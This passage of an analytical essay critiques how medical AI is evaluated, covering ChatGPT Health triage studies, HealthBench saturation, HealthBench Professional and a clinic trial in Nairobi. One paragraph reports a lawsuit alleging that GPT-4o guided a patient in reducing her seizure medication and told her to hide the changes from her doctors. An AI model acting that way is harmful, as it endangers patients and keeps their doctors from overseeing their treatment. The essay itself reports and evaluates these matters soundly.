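Only one of the four changes, playing down the symptoms, had a statistically significant effect, and only in scenarios with two acceptable levels. In those scenarios it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, and about half of the changes in recommendation were towards less urgent care. The study found no significant effect of race, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a harmful one. The same referee noted that most of the variations hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

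### The suicide alerts

ChatGPT can display a banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when the banner appeared, using seven cases of suicidal thoughts, again in two versions and under 16 conditions. It appeared in only four of the 14 scenarios. For one patient who had thought about a method of suicide, the banner always appeared when the message contained no test results and never appeared when it included normal ones.

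Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts don't quite support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the patient had a method in mind, 23 of 96 where the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 where the patient had only passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. Two scenarios account for most of the difference between the first two groups. "Erratic" would be a better description, though erratic alerts are still a serious problem. According to OpenAI figures reported by Medical Economics, more than a million users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

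A reply can recommend enough urgency even when the banner is missing. In the psychiatric scenarios with one correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in only 1 of 64 responses.

### OpenAI's reply and a replication

OpenAI responded through spokespeople rather than through Singhal. They welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. They told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which the patient can answer follow-up questions, not for reaching a verdict from one message. The company also said it keeps updating the model, Pulse Today reported. At launch, OpenAI had said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

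That disclaimer is a weak defence. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT Health partly as a way to judge how urgently to see a clinician, and that HealthBench tests emergency referrals. The objection about follow-up questions is much stronger, because the researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. This prevented it from seeking context, which HealthBench rewards. The researchers replied that complete, well-organised messages should make the task easier, so real users would probably get worse advice. That is plausible for people who describe their symptoms badly, but it doesn't account for what a good follow-up question could reveal.

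*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they gave the original 60 scenarios to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used four formats, changing the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. When a model answered in prose, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each converted its advice into a letter. Both were among the six models, so they also judged their own answers.

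| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all scenarios | Under-triage of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The emergency column covers the same four scenarios as the original 52%. The most natural format came closest to that figure, which counts against the argument that a more realistic test would vindicate the models. But none of these prose answers told the patient to wait for days. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically said to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The language models that converted the answers scored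 this as a C, which counted as a miss.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment by the same group, using an asthma case the group had written, three of five models each chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 tries, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when answering in prose. The group first concluded that the answer format, not the models, caused the failures, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication. It now says only that the format changes the measured result, because having to pick a letter may also change the advice a model gives.

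### The model or the test?

The dispute is about both the model and the test, and which matters more depends on the finding. The 52% figure mostly reflects the test, because it rests on two illnesses and the equivalent figure for other models ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format.

The asthma case with test results seems to show a real fault in ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the same kind of prompt, with the same requirement to answer with a letter, and the models chose the emergency room in all 12 tries, so the format can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, which the researchers' log lists as a version of GPT-5 mini. The replication used only one of the 16 variants, but ChatGPT Health got that one wrong too.

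When the test results are left out, the disagreement is partly about medicine. The original team removed the readings that made the danger plain but kept the same correct answer. Without those readings, the other models also usually chose a less urgent option, and the physician who checked the replication did not think the patient clearly needed an emergency room.

The alerts are mainly a product problem, because whether a banner appears depends little on how the model words its advice. Even so, few people in a crisis would write a message formatted like a medical record.

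Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. That would test OpenAI's defence directly, and OpenAI could have published such a test before it opened the product to all adult users in the US on 23 July 2026.

Even a scripted emergency would not cover every dangerous answer. TMTPost reports that the parents of a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 have sued OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o guided their daughter in gradually reducing her seizure medication and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors. The allegations concern an older model, not ChatGPT Health. If they are true, the dangerous advice concerned a long-term treatment, which a test of how urgently someone needs care would not have examined.

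## Tests that stay hard, and studies in real clinics

A test that measures the right thing can still become useless for comparing models once their scores are too close to the maximum, a problem called saturation. If two models each answer about 95% of MedQA's 1,273 questions correctly, each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

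Singhal wants health benchmarks to be challenging as well as meaningful and trustworthy. In February 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that models had reached 95% or 100% on all the earlier benchmarks worth anything, while HealthBench remained unsaturated. If a model already gets nearly full marks on a test, developers can't use that test to see whether a new model is better. They can still use it to check whether the new model is worse, for example on a set of emergencies that the old one handled entirely correctly.

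### How HealthBench Hard held up

To build HealthBench Hard, OpenAI took 1,000 conversations that models from several companies had handled worst, keeping those that still seemed to be of high quality. OpenAI published these scores for its own models, in percent:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
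| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

GPT-4o scored zero partly because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. Its actual average may have been negative, since the scoring method turns negative averages into zero. The selection can also inflate later models' scores. Older models probably did badly on some of these conversations through bad luck, and a new model would tend to do better on those even if it were no more capable. On the full HealthBench set, which doesn't have this problem, GPT-5-thinking still scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o, so much of the progress was real.

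After that, scores on HealthBench Hard stopped rising. In February 2026 Singhal put OpenAI's performance at "around 40%" and competitors' in the 20s, although GPT-5-thinking had scored 46.2% the previous summer. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard*, a page on a site that tracks model scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1% in June 2026, or 33.1% after an adjustment for length. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become worse at medicine in that year. Brevity is a likelier explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged only 1,751 characters and the original scoring tends to favour long answers. Different graders or settings may also have contributed. Models still had plenty of room to improve on HealthBench Hard, but its scores had become a poor guide to whether they were improving.

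HealthBench Consensus left little room for improvement from the start. By the time of GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini scored 96.5%, slightly above the larger model. But the remaining failures matter more on this test, because most of the physicians consulted had agreed that each criterion applied. Cutting the failure rate from 11.3% to 4.3% was a substantial improvement, though it looks small next to the gains on HealthBench Hard.

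A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between models long before they approach full marks. In *InclusionMed*, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) reran eight medical benchmarks on the same eight models, from GPT-6 Astra down to much smaller ones. Three tests of medical knowledge were saturated, with at least three models scoring 85 or more out of 100. HealthBench was not saturated, but the models' scores on it had a standard deviation of 4 points or less, so the researchers dropped it from their index. Singhal was right that models had not reached the top of HealthBench's range, but by November 2026 the full set was no longer very good at ranking them.

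### Hard questions and disputed ones

Selecting conversations that models fail may also select ones on which physicians disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations have faulty or disputed criteria, and models fail all of them. Models also fail a fifth of the other 900, or 180. In a "hard" test made from these 280 failures, 36% of the conversations would have faulty or disputed criteria, compared with 10% in the original set.

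HealthBench Hard can't consist mostly of such cases, or GPT-5-thinking could hardly have earned 46% of the points. But OpenAI's models may have gained some of their points on disputed questions by learning the preferences of HealthBench's physicians in training. Singhal reported lower scores for competitors, which fits this explanation but would also fit if OpenAI's models were better at health questions.

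A direct test would have new physicians grade the same models' answers to hard and ordinary conversations. If they disagreed much more often about the hard ones, the highest score a good model could reasonably reach would be well below 100%. Physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time in OpenAI's earlier check, so disputed cases are probably somewhat concentrated among the hard conversations, but that check can't show how much.

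### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI tried to make its next test harder and better checked. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), with Singhal as last author, introduced a benchmark of 525 tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. The tasks cover advice about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly reviewed the criteria for each task, in three phases.

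The team started with 15,079 candidate conversations and selected from them so that those that were difficult for recent OpenAI models made up about 3.5 times their normal share. In about a third of the final tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail. For comparison, physicians in the relevant specialty answered every task, with unlimited time and web access.

The April scores below are from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the September scores are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

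| Date in 2026 | Model or group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| April | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| April | Physicians | 43.7 |
| April | Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
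| September | Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

The comparison with physicians is hard to interpret. The choice of tasks favoured the physicians, because OpenAI added tasks that were difficult for its models, not for doctors. But specialists with unlimited time got less than half the available points, which suggests that meeting the criteria takes more than doctors normally write. GPT-5.4 is the standard grader, including for its own answers.

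Most of the models already beat the physicians' score when the test launched, though even the best had room to improve. The best result for a model on its own rose by 15 points in five months. At that rate, it would pass 90 by mid-2027. The best result for any system rose by only 4 points, because ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical sources, had already reached 59. The September figures are each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so they may slightly overstate the gain.

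In November the InclusionMed researchers kept HealthBench Professional in their index because it still separated models. The median score of their ten leading models was 69.1 on patient communication but 48.8 on safety and ethics and 47.0 on medical calculation. Among the types of criteria, the models did worst on those about gathering and clarifying information, a skill that exam questions leave out. They met 66.1% of these criteria by weight.

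A test can also stay hard by requiring a model to get a whole consultation right. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 tasks with simulated patients, and the best of 31 models reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of them. When a model also had to ask every essential question and take every required action, the best result was 29.4%. Strict scoring produces much of that difference because small error rates add up over many steps, though a single missed step can harm a patient.

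### AI Consult in Nairobi

None of these tests shows whether a model improves care. In July 2025, two months after HealthBench came out, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues argued in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the main obstacle had become a "model-implementation gap" between what models could do and how clinics used them, rather than model quality. Singhal was the last author, and seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which funded the study.

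The study covered AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. When a clinician finishes part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell with optional advice, or a red warning. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but still makes every decision.

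Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. In the end 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, though its counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. After a month of induction, the main study period ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

A panel of 108 physicians chosen by OpenAI, 29 of them from Kenya, judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The results for the main period were:

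| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. That is a useful improvement, but errors were still very common.

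The physicians judged only the written notes from each visit. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. This may explain part of the large fall in history-taking errors, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions. The physicians also agreed with one another only modestly more often than they would have by chance. Since they didn't know which group a visit belonged to, this inconsistency was more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

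When GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the notes instead, the measured reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 21.5% and 19.1%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. The same could happen with any benchmark graded by a language model.

The best evidence for the implementation gap comes from the induction month. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily have been due to chance, and clinicians left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda made the software faster, asked respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the effect on treatment errors roughly tripled.

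The tool used GPT-4o throughout, the same model family that scored zero on HealthBench Hard. That score would have been a bad reason to keep the model out of these clinics. The tool was beneficial, but the median visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it.

### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size, so it doesn't rule out an effect on health.

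Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. One patient in each group died. In both cases the software had produced red warnings that might have prevented the death. In the group without access, it recorded the warnings without showing them to the clinician. In the group with access, it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

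Singhal later told The Cognitive Revolution that the study had found "a statistically significant improvement in diagnosis and treatment outcomes". This is accurate only if "outcomes" means errors that physicians found in the notes. The study did not find that patients got better, but most listeners would probably take his words that way, especially as the host said in the introduction that outcomes had improved for patients.

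### Monitoring real conversations

Singhal described clinic studies as a step between offline tests and monitoring. Offline tests can catch problems before anyone is hurt, but they cover only the situations written into them. Monitoring uses software to look for problems in real conversations after release. It covers what people actually ask, but it finds problems only after people have received the answers.

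In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the original share. If that was 1%, the new rate would still mean 2.9 million flagged responses per billion. The monitors may also miss errors, and the questions people ask may have changed over those two months.

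Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in their everyday work. According to The Decoder, Singhal said the doctors rated 99.6% of responses in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate. This trial is closer to real use than HealthBench, but it still measures doctors' opinions of the answers rather than patient outcomes.

### When lay people use the chatbot

Doctors' ratings and automatic flags don't show whether an ordinary person can use the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in a UK study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

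On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick out the right suggestion from the models' answers.

Together with the Penda study, this makes a strong case that a model's score is not enough. GPT-4o helped trained clinicians when the software checked their notes automatically, but it did not help lay people who had to decide what to tell it. The comparison is limited because the British participants dealt with invented cases and newer models ask more follow-up questions. HealthBench can't show the difficulty lay people had, because it evaluates only the model's next reply. InclusionMed's index has no benchmark mainly about helping patients and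 the public.

### OpenAI as examiner

OpenAI also writes the tests it uses to advertise its products. The Decoder raised this when HealthBench Professional came out. OpenAI answered that the tasks are public and that its models also lead on outside evaluations, including Stanford's MedHELM. It could have added that it selected tasks that were difficult for its own models, which should put those models at a disadvantage.

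The InclusionMed results give the objection some support. Among the ten leading models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest HealthBench Professional score in all six named specialties. It came seventh on PhysicianBench, which OpenAI did not write, scoring 46% against 62% for Claude Fable 5.1. PhysicianBench has models work with electronic health records, so Astra may simply be better at answering questions than at working with records. Astra also had the highest average for reasoning. Half of that average comes from diagnostic cases that the InclusionMed team prepared, though another OpenAI model graded those answers.

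A company also has a conflict of interest when it tests its own models and reports the results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that OpenAI's documentation gave "barely any details" about an internal test of false statements, not even the number of questions. Their complaint was not about health, and HealthBench Professional is much more open. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders rerun the test, but it doesn't show them how much training on its physicians' views has helped OpenAI's models.
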